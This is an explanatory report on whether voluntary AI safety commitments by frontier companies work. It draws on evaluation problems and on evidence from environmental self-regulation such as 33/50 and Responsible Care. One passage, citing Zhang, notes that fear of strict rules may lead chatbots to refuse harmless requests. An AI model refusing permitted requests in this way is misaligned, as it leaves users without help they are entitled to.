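# How Well Voluntary AI Governance by Companies Works: The Evidence and the Conditions for Success

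## What is voluntary corporate AI governance, and what would it mean for it to work?

Voluntary corporate AI governance is the set of rules and promises that AI companies adopt about their own conduct when the law does not require them to. For example, a company may publish a policy on when it will hold back a dangerous model, agree on testing standards with its competitors, or promise a government that outsiders may examine its systems. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train models that are among the most capable at the time.

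*Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review for the British government of about 100 sources, notes that governments turn to such arrangements partly because they are quick to set up and cost the state little. But a company faces no legal penalty for breaking the promise itself. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a company can then stay out, sign and change nothing, carry out part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can check.

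### From private policy to law

Voluntary rules differ in how much government is involved. At one end, a company writes its own policy. Google and Microsoft had posted AI principles on their websites by 2023, but according to *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023), it was still unclear how closely practice followed them. Safety frameworks, which companies began to publish that year, are more specific. They link dangerous model capabilities to safeguards or to limits on development and release. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework should specify what protections the company must have in place before anyone outside the company can use it.

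Companies also write rules together. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety practices, and by the end of 2024 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company's own policy and an industry's common code both count as self-regulation, meaning rules that a company or industry writes and applies to itself. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, suggests that large purchasers, investors and insurers could also press AI companies by making safety a condition of doing business.

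Further along the scale, government asks for the promise or supplies the standard. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) describes. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments include testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

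In Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced further promises from 16 companies. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next AI summit, in France (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The most recent agreement came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed on their first deadlines in December, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

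Co-regulation goes further than these promises. Industry writes or applies the rules, and government sets the aims or enforces them. British advertising works roughly this way. An industry body polices advertisements and can refer cases to the communications regulator, Ofcom, for further action. Ordinary law, such as the European Union's AI Act, is furthest from voluntary governance.

McEntaggart and colleagues use a five-step scale from Bartle and Vass to classify schemes between no regulation and full statutory regulation. A scheme is "tacit" if government has little explicit role in it, and "facilitated" if government encourages or endorses it without giving it the full force of law. The other three types rest on statute. Parliament may give legal powers to an industry scheme ("devolved"), a public authority may hand over some of its own powers ("delegated"), or a regulator and industry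 may run legally backed rules together ("co-operative"). The Frontier Model Forum counts as tacit, and the promises companies made in Washington and Seoul count as facilitated. Safety frameworks are harder to classify because some companies wrote them on their own initiative before promising governments that they would publish them.

An arrangement can also move along the scale. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the official text of that year's commitments, companies say they intend their promises to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. The 2026 accord includes the weaker statement that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

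### Four meanings of "effective"

People who say that a voluntary commitment works may mean that companies adopt it, that they comply with it, that it changes their conduct, or that it reduces harm.

Adoption means signing a promise or publishing a policy. It is easy to check because governments and companies publish the names of signatories, but those names do not show what the signatories did afterward. Adoption matters because a scheme that few companies join cannot achieve much, however well its members behave. McEntaggart and colleagues cite the self-regulation of food marketing to children as a case where low participation defeated the purpose.

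Compliance means doing what the promise or policy says. To show compliance, an evaluator needs a commitment precise enough that a company could break it, and evidence of what the company did. The company holds most of that evidence and often has no obligation to share it. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, describes a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements. In 118 of them, firms did not have to report the results of their compliance monitoring, and 47 did not require monitoring.

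A promise changes a company's conduct only if the company acts differently than it would have without the promise. Perfect compliance does not show that this happened, because a company can promise to do what it already does. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what the company would have done otherwise.

An effect on harm is harder still to show, because it requires evidence both that companies changed their conduct in response and that the change made people safer. Borck, Coglianese and Nash treat that second link as a separate empirical problem in *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs*, and a Canadian case shows why. Canada requires factories to report their toxic releases, in the hope that publicity will lead them to cut pollution voluntarily. Between 1993 and 1998, reported on-site releases fell by 30% in weight. But when Harrison and a colleague adjusted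 the figures for how poisonous each substance was, they found a 9% increase.

Unlike most harms from factories, some of the harms that AI companies promise to prevent, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence for or against any promise.

Evaluators tend to measure what is easy to count. Harrison notes that even government agencies assessing ordinary regulation prefer to measure "outputs", such as the number of inspections, rather than "outcomes", such as emissions, or "impacts" on health and the environment. The temptation to do this is stronger with voluntary schemes, because data on outcomes may not exist or may belong to the companies.

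### The missing comparison group

Comparing companies that joined a scheme with companies that did not gives a misleading measure of the scheme's effect on conduct if the two groups already differed. If careful companies sign a pledge and careless ones refuse, the signatories will look better a year later even if the pledge changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect.

Medical researchers avoid the problem by randomly choosing who receives a drug, so that the people who don't receive it form a fair comparison group, but governments don't assign pledges at random. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih write in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that the decision to join "may not be random" and may be correlated with the results. McEntaggart and colleagues found only one study with an experimental design in the literature they reviewed.

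An American programme called 33/50 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals, by a third by the end of 1992 and by half by the end of 1995. By 1995 the total had fallen by 55%, and many people, including the agency, cited the programme as a success. Harrison took the figure apart:

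- The agency measured from 1988, three years before the programme began. More than a quarter of the reported cuts came before the launch. Measured from 1990, the total fell by 47%.
- Companies that never joined cut their releases too, by 36% between 1990 and 1995. Participants cut theirs by 55%, which leaves an extra 19 percentage points.
- Participants accounted for somewhat under three fifths of all releases in 1990. Their extra effort therefore amounts to about 11% of the national total.

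Harrison concludes that the programme probably did reduce releases, but by less than 11% of the total. Harrison considers 11% too high because the companies that signed up may already have been inclined to make deep cuts and joined to get credit for them.

Self-selection can make a voluntary programme look more or less effective than it is. Harrison recounts a dispute over energy-saving programmes of the 1970s. Some analysts argued that the people who join are those for whom change is cheapest, so simply comparing them with non-joiners overstates the programme's benefit. Another replied that people join because they have the most to gain, and that without the programme they would have done less than the non-joiners, so the comparison understates the benefit. Harrison finds understatement more likely when a programme pays people to take part, and overstatement more likely when it offers only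 recognition. AI pledges look more like the second kind, so a simple comparison would probably overstate their effect.

Researchers could run these calculations on 33/50 only because a separate law required factories to report their releases whether or not they had joined. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used those mandatory figures in their study of the programme because earlier work had found that companies' voluntary disclosures were strategically biased. When the first AI companies signed voluntary commitments in July 2023, there was no comparable public record of model testing.

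### Following one promise: outside testing before release

A promise to let outsiders test a model before its public release can illustrate all four meanings. Such testing is usually red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it could fail or be misused.

Adoption looks high, since all 16 signatories of the White House commitments promised external red-teaming, but the scope of that promise is less clear. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the companies had committed to internal and external testing of AI systems "before their release", while an accompanying document limited promises about particular models to those more powerful than the current industry frontier, which then included GPT-4. In September 2023 the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The Seoul text is less definite. Its signatories affirm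 a commitment to current best practices, including external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, but that clause does not require the testing to happen before release. Under the more detailed clauses, companies are asked only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk.

The evidence on compliance is patchy. Wang and colleagues gave each company a one or a zero for external red-teaming, depending on whether its own public documents showed that it had taken place. A one means that some outside testing happened, but it doesn't show how long the testers had or what they could see. Governments have had trouble getting access to companies' systems. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three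 had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British institute and its American counterpart did carry out a joint pre-deployment test in 2024, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists among its sources.

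The Bletchley promise concerned access for governments, whereas the White House text refers to "independent domain experts". A company could therefore have met the White House commitment by hiring its own specialists, without yet giving the British institute access. Some companies also decide for themselves whether outside testing is needed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that provides for outside tests of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them.

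Some of the companies would probably have tested even without signing. The law firm WilmerHale said in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already practised red-teaming when they signed. The same doubt applies to the 2026 accord, because its signatories were already taking some of its steps or had previously promised to, as the Associated Press reported in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

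Wang and colleagues found that the six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and that early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. Membership may have improved the companies' conduct, but it is just as possible that companies already serious about safety joined the Forum and signed early. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

There is also no good comparison group. Seven of the original Seoul signatories, including xAI, Mistral and Samsung, had not signed the White House commitments, so an evaluator could compare their testing with that of the White House signatories. But six of the seven are based outside the United States, and the comparison would cover only the ten months before they made similar promises in Seoul. Asking the companies what they would have done otherwise is not much better. Harrison warns that firms hoping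 to avoid regulation want officials to believe they already have enough reason to behave well without it, which biases any answer they give.

Outside testing reduces harm only if the testers find a danger that the company's own staff missed, the company fixes it or withholds the model, and doing so prevents damage that would otherwise have occurred. A count of misuse incidents cannot isolate this effect, because the count also rises with the number of users and depends on what less careful competitors release. Wang and colleagues did not attempt to measure harm.

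### Why researchers reach opposite verdicts

Careful people can look at the same record of outside testing and disagree about whether the commitment to it worked, sometimes because they are judging different versions of the commitment. For example, a company that released a model weaker than GPT-4 in August 2023 without any outside testing would have broken the commitment as the White House summarised it for the public, but kept it as the official text defined it.

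People also disagree about how to interpret a lack of public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their compliance. They nevertheless scored a company zero wherever they found insufficient public evidence, reasoning that companies that advocate transparency can fairly be judged by what they disclose. Critics and defenders may therefore disagree about whether a zero means a company broke its promise or only failed to document keeping it. The average score of 53% doesn't settle this by itself, because it measures documented compliance. Actual compliance could be higher, or lower if the companies' documents overstate what they did.

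The deepest disagreements are about what to compare a voluntary scheme with. Harrison distinguishes three baselines: conditions in some earlier year, what would have happened without the scheme, and what a different policy would have achieved. Someone using the first will count any improvement since that year as success, while someone who thinks a law could have been passed may see the same improvement as a lost opportunity. Harrison adds that people often compare regulation with perfect compliance but voluntary schemes with doing nothing, which favors voluntary schemes before any evidence is considered.

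Reactions to the 2026 accord divided along these lines within a day. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Proof that all six companies had kept their promises would not settle this disagreement, because Pascal objects to relying on companies' promises at all.

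## Why would a company keep a promise that no one can enforce?

Whether to rely on a company's promise depends partly on what the company would lose by breaking it. Even without a legal penalty, customers, employees and legislators can respond to a breach in ways that cost the company money.

### What companies gain by keeping promises

Some promises are profitable to keep. Testing a model before release, for example, can reveal faults that would have driven customers away. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, describe the hope that such programmes will lead managers to find improvements that are in their own interest. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, doubt that many such improvements remain in pollution control, because firms have already made the easy ones. A well-run company would also probably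 take a profitable measure without promising to.

A good reputation helps a company with customers and staff. Coglianese and Nash report that firms in voluntary programmes tend to spend more on advertising and to care more about customers' goodwill than other firms. AI companies also compete for a small pool of skilled researchers, some of whom may leave an employer that abandons its safety promises.

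Fear of liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if it promised nothing, because the victims of an accident can sue either way. Careful testing makes an accident less likely and, if one happens anyway, helps the company argue that it took reasonable care. If the company broke a promise, the victims' lawyers may present that as evidence of carelessness.

Companies also hope to avoid regulation or shape it. A voluntary scheme that works gives them an argument against a new law, and if a law comes anyway, legislators may copy rules the company already follows. Existing regulators may also be more lenient with volunteers. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Innes and Sam of 33/50, the American programme on toxic chemicals. Inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, although the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had promised participants no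 special treatment.

Finally, some leaders sincerely want to prevent harm. Coglianese and Nash describe research on Performance Track, an EPA programme for facilities that promised to do more than the law required. Members differed from non-members in how strongly their managers supported joining and how closely they tied the organisation's identity to environmental excellence. But shareholders can replace a leader who gives up too much profit. A sincere leader may also break a promise to pause, believing that pausing would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

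### A condition for keeping a promise

A simple condition combines these motives. A company that follows its own interests will keep a promise if:

b + pR + dL ≥ c + m

The left side is what the company gains, or avoids losing, by keeping the promise, and the right side is what keeping it costs. The private benefit, b, includes direct commercial gains, lower liability and whatever value the leaders place on preventing harm. The table applies the condition to a cheap promise and a costly one. All the figures are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

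| Term | Meaning | Testing a model before release | Halting a release for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Private benefit of keeping the promise | 8 | 50 |
| p | Chance that outsiders notice a breach | 50% | 90% |
| R | Reputational loss if they notice | 20 | 300 |
| d | Added chance of binding rules after a breach | 0.2% | 10% |
| L | Cost of those rules to the company | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| c | Direct cost of keeping the promise | 6 | 100 |
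| m | Profit from market share lost to rivals | 4 | 900 |
| b + pR + dL | Total gain | 22 | 520 |
| c + m | Total cost | 10 | 1,000 |

The company tests its model because the benefit of 22 exceeds the cost of 10. But if no outsider could detect a skipped test, p would be zero, and so would d, because legislators do not react to a breach they never hear about. The benefit would then fall to 8, below the cost of 10, and the company would skip the test. A vaguely worded promise has a similar effect, because the company can plausibly deny breaking it.

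The company does not halt the release, even though a breach would probably be noticed and would badly damage its reputation. With the other figures unchanged, it would halt only if a breach raised the chance of binding rules by 34 percentage points instead of 10, or if its losses to rivals fell from $900 million to $420 million. A company that has kept its cheap promises may therefore still break an expensive one.

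The condition does not include harm to the public. If a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage to strangers, that damage affects the company's decision only through lawsuits, lost reputation, the threat of new laws or the consciences of the company's leaders.

### The threat of regulation

Economists have studied the regulatory threat, dL, more closely than any other part of the condition. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who negotiate a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they don't reach one.

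Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a law would cost a factory $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The factory expects to lose $30 million on average, so it gains from any agreement that costs less than that and removes the threat. The regulator can gain too, because without an agreement it has a 70% chance of getting nothing. If the chance of legislation rises to 80%, the factory will accept an agreement that costs up to $80 million.

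Segerson and Miceli find that when there is only one firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much pollution it prevents depends on how likely legislation is. When legislation is unlikely, the agreement generally prevents little pollution. When it is likely enough, the agreement may achieve the level of pollution control that is best for society. Coglianese and Nash also cite the economists' later article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), for the point that a voluntary programme may cost the firm and the regulator less than a mandatory one but also protect the environment less.

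Companies can influence the threat of legislation as well as respond to it. In the model from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), organising for a law is costly for consumers, so firms can discourage them by cutting pollution voluntarily. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of legislation depends on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. This model still produces an agreement that improves social welfare and is more efficient than the pollution quota the legislature would otherwise have imposed. A promise can therefore have value even if a company makes it to avoid a law.

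However, if a promise succeeds in preventing a law, companies may lose their reason to keep it. If legislators move on once the companies have signed, d falls toward zero while c and m stay the same. Coglianese and Nash report a related worry that voluntary programmes take pressure off politicians to make difficult regulatory decisions.

The threat of regulation also has to be believable. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, write that American agencies cannot credibly threaten new regulation because Congress limits their role in policymaking. The threat was more believable for the 33/50 programme than for most. Before the programme began, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals it covered under the Clean Air Act, so companies had reason to expect rules without a new vote in Congress.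 The threat was less believable for the White House's AI commitments, because a president cannot pass a law alone.

### Free riding

When legislators threaten a whole industry, each company would prefer that the others satisfy them. This is called free riding, because the company benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

Suppose the company's rivals also promise a six-month halt, so that halting costs it $300 million in lost market share instead of $900 million, and $400 million in total. If legislators would still respond to this company's breach by making binding rules 10 percentage points more likely, the company keeps its promise, because breaking it would cost $520 million.

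But legislators may judge the industry as a whole. Suppose the chance of binding rules rises by 10 percentage points if every company breaks its promise, and each of N equal companies accounts for an equal share of that increase. The company then gains $(320 + 200/N) million from halting.

| Number of companies | Added chance of rules from one breach | Expected cost to the company that breaks its promise | Expected cost to all the others | Gain from halting | Does it halt at a cost of 400? |
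|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 100 | 100 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 points | 40 | 160 | 360 | No |
| 10 | 1 point | 20 | 180 | 340 | No |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 10 | 190 | 330 | No |

In every row, each breach does $200 million of expected damage to the industry, but the company responsible bears less of it as the number of companies grows. With five companies, none has reason to keep its promise alone, so all five break theirs. Each then loses $270 million in reputation and $200 million from the higher chance of regulation, for a total of $470 million. If all five had kept their promises and halted, each would have lost only $350 million after counting its private benefit.

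Segerson and Miceli likewise find that free riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely when there are several firms. But it does not always prevent one. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. The table gives their profits in dollars, with Firm 1's first.

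| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both take part, each cuts two units and earns $96. Either firm could earn $100 by leaving, because the other would then make the whole cut. The remaining firm has good reason to stay, because it earns $84 by cutting four units alone and would earn only $64 if it gave up and the regulator imposed the tax. So one firm meets the target while the other free rides.

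Dawson and Segerson prove a similar result for any number of identical firms. There is always a stable outcome in which the industry meets its target, with the smallest number of firms taking part that still leaves each of them better off than paying the tax. If their example had ten firms and a target of 80 units, four firms would cut five units each and the other six none. The target would be met, but at two and a half times the total cost of sharing the cuts equally, because each further cut costs a firm more than the last.

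This outcome is more hopeful than the one in the halting example because Dawson and Segerson assume a definite target and a regulator who will certainly act if the industry misses it. Each of the four participants knows that leaving would bring on the tax, whereas a single breach in the halting example only makes regulation slightly more likely.

Their result also depends on the fact that emissions add up, so some firms can compensate for others by cutting more. AI safety often lacks this feature, because a company cannot offset a competitor's dangerous release by testing its own models more thoroughly.

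### Voluntary programmes as clubs

One way to reduce free riding is to give members a benefit that outsiders cannot share. Potoski and Prakash compare voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. A golf club can keep out people who do not pay, and one member's use of the course need not spoil it for another. Similarly, only members of a voluntary programme can use its label, and one company can use it without stopping another from doing so. Members gain a good reputation from the programme and, in return, bear the cost of meeting its standards.

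The label is useful because customers, investors and regulators cannot easily see how a company behaves and may not believe what it says about itself. A company can also change its own policy whenever it likes, as AI companies have done in retreating from promises to pause. A club's rules can be harder to change. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, requires approval from two thirds of the members that helped develop a standard and three quarters of all voting members.

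Strict standards make the label more valuable but membership more burdensome. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox": the programmes that offer the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members, because governments set demanding entry requirements for them. The 33/50 programme was easy to join and attracted many companies, but efforts to continue it failed when the EPA tried to add entry conditions. If every company joins a club, though, membership does little to show which of them are the most careful.

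Members may also join and then ignore the rules, which Potoski and Prakash call shirking. The three remedies they describe, or "swords", are outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. In the condition above, audits and disclosure raise p, the chance that someone notices a breach, while the threat of expulsion raises R, the reputational loss. *Calling all volunteers* (2020), a review of environmental self-regulation, reports that companies are less likely to free ride in programmes that can monitor members and enforce the rules, but that most programmes fall short on this.

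Weak enforcement affects who joins as well as how they behave. If no one checks, a company with a poor record can easily acquire a good name, while a company with a good record gains little from sharing a label with it. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox and Nash studied it in a 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes. Potoski and Prakash cite that comparison as evidence that some programmes attract environmental leaders and others attract laggards. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was especially vulnerable to this problem because it had neither effective outside inspection nor a way to punish members that ignored its standards.

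A voluntary programme full of poor performers may still succeed. Potoski and Prakash point out that these companies have more room to improve, so a programme that makes them improve may achieve more than one that admits only companies that already behave well. The risk is that poor performers join and nothing makes them improve.

Some sociologists put less weight on punishment, arguing that members of an industry can teach one another good practice and make careless conduct embarrassing. Potoski and Prakash treat it as an open empirical question whether such norms are enough to prevent shirking.

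Companies may get no reward for joining even an honest voluntary programme. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors may penalise a chemical company for staying out of a programme that its competitors have joined, yet give it no credit for joining. This gives a company a reason to sign up but little reason to do more than the minimum afterward. AI companies may face the same incentive when a government publishes a list of signatories.

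### Can market pressure do the job?

Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that AI companies under enough competitive pressure will keep improving their models and reducing their risks voluntarily. The paper builds on the economist Harold Demsetz's criticism of policymakers who compare an imperfect reality with an ideal alternative. Zhang argues that critics of self-regulation must show that government would do better, not just that companies regulate themselves badly. In Zhang's view, governments often lack technical expertise, struggle to gather information and react slowly.

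Regulation also has drawbacks that its supporters may overlook. Zhang's example is a 2023 Chinese measure on generative AI, which Zhang says requires close to zero risk. Companies that fear breaking such a rule may make their chatbots refuse harmless requests, which leaves users worse off.

The argument is most convincing for faults that customers notice quickly. A business that buys a coding assistant will soon learn whether the code works and may be able to change suppliers long before a legislature could amend a testing standard. Repeat business strengthens the incentive. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, models a monopolist whose customers struggle to judge its products' environmental quality. The monopolist may supply low quality in a single round of sales, but dealing with customers repeatedly can give it reason to build a good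 reputation.

Zhang offers no data on how often market pressure works, saying only that self-regulation "sometimes proves effective", especially when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public expects. That condition does not hold for many of the dangers covered by the White House and Seoul commitments. Customers cannot tell whether a company properly tested its chatbot's ability to help with a biological attack. They also gain no more from the test than anyone else, because an attack could harm people who have never used the product. Both b and p may therefore be close to zero for a promise to run such a test.

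Telling customers more would only partly solve this, because customers free ride too, benefiting when others pay extra to reward responsible companies. Potoski and Prakash cite a study by Hainmueller and Hiscox in which women were more likely to buy clothes after learning that the makers belonged to a programme to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men or on shoppers in outlet stores.

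Green products do better when the buyer also gains personally. People buy organic food partly for their health, and efficient appliances reduce their energy bills. By the same reasoning, market pressure should do more to make companies improve their AI systems' accuracy and protect customers' privacy than to make them protect strangers from misuse.

Zhang is right that a government may write a bad testing rule because it knows less than the companies. But a government has a reason to consider everyone a dangerous release could harm, including people who never buy the product. It can also change companies' incentives without designing the safeguards itself, for example by requiring them to publish test results or pay for the damage they cause.

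## Did voluntary environmental programmes change what companies did?

A voluntary programme is easiest to assess when there is an independent record of what the companies promised to improve. For toxic pollution in the United States, that record is the Toxic Release Inventory, which was also used to assess 33/50. Since 1987, factories that handle more than a set quantity of any listed chemical have had to report their releases to the EPA every year. The companies produce the figures themselves, and the figures contain errors, but a company cannot lawfully withhold those that look bad.

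### Responsible Care in its first decade

In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, waste and worker safety.

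The codes required companies to set up certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could choose by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

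King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.

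Companies whose plants polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox used a method that compares each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so chance could explain it. That method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it slowed progress.

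The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have contributed to the improvement among non-members by drawing critics' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was. However, Coglianese and Nash consider the effects of voluntary programmes on non-members weak at best.

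Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to deal with the selection effect more directly. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, explains that companies that struggle to cut pollution may join in the hope of learning from others, in which case slow progress would be a reason for joining rather than a result of it. They also distrust the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

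The method, known as instrumental variables, relies on factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. If, for example, local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find membership more worthwhile and join. Its Louisiana plant would then enter the programme too, although nobody had pressed Dow to change anything there. If plants that enter for reasons like this then pollute less than similar plants outside the programme, the programme probably caused the difference. The method would mislead if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, because that plant would have improved even without the programme.

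The working paper covers 2,735 plants. Without correcting for self-selection, it found air pollution per employee about 20% higher at members' plants. Correcting for self-selection shrank the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was no longer statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published study, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, found members' pollution 15.9% above that of comparable plants, or about four years of reductions at the average plant's rate of 4% a year. The two versions differ on whether Responsible Care increased pollution, but neither found that it reduced pollution on average.

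The programme appears to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%. When they instead matched members to similar non-members, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the estimates differ more than fourfold, but even the lower one implies savings of $180 million a year.

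Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because accidents did them more harm. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and injure its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Accidents also threatened the rest of the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the damage one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Members therefore had more reason to press one another on safety than on everyday emissions.

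### What outside certification added

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would make Responsible Care more effective. When Lenox's findings drew attention in 2002, an industry representative responded by pointing to a new security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). That year the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

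Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on pollution. They compared how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. For example, if emissions fell by 30% at members' plants and by 25% elsewhere, this method would attribute five percentage points of the fall to certification, assuming that emissions would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

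In a preliminary 2013 draft of their study, which used a larger sample, the result depended on the measure. Emissions fell by more pounds at certified plants than elsewhere, but no faster in percentage terms. Members' plants had higher emissions to begin with, and a 30% cut removes 30,000 pounds from a plant that releases 100,000 but only 15,000 from one that releases 50,000.

Certification doesn't seem to have made plants safer either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examined 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

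These results do not show that outside audits are useless, because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, and no one required the company to reach a particular level of emissions. The programme also had less left to achieve, since laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to the 2013 draft. The draft also cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions.

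### 33/50 and the trend behind it

Unlike Responsible Care, the EPA's 33/50 programme set a numerical target for total releases. But the agency did not assign each company a share of the reduction, and companies could refuse to join or drop out without penalty. Those that took part received publicity and certificates in return.

*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies and found that the programme led to significant reductions in pollution. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) examined companies from 19 manufacturing industries and concluded instead that the decline between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. According to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008), Vidovic and Khanna argue that the earlier result disappears once the analysis allows for changes over time.

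A trend that began before a programme can look like the programme's effect. Suppose a factory released 100 tonnes of a chemical in 1988 and, because of new equipment, releases 10% less each year after that. Its owner joins 33/50 in 1991 but does nothing differently. The factory's releases averaged about 90 tonnes a year from 1988 to 1990 and about 60 tonnes a year from 1991 to 1995. A researcher who compared the two periods would credit the programme with a 34% cut that would have happened without it. The researcher should instead test whether releases fell faster after the factory joined than before, or faster than at similar factories that did not join.

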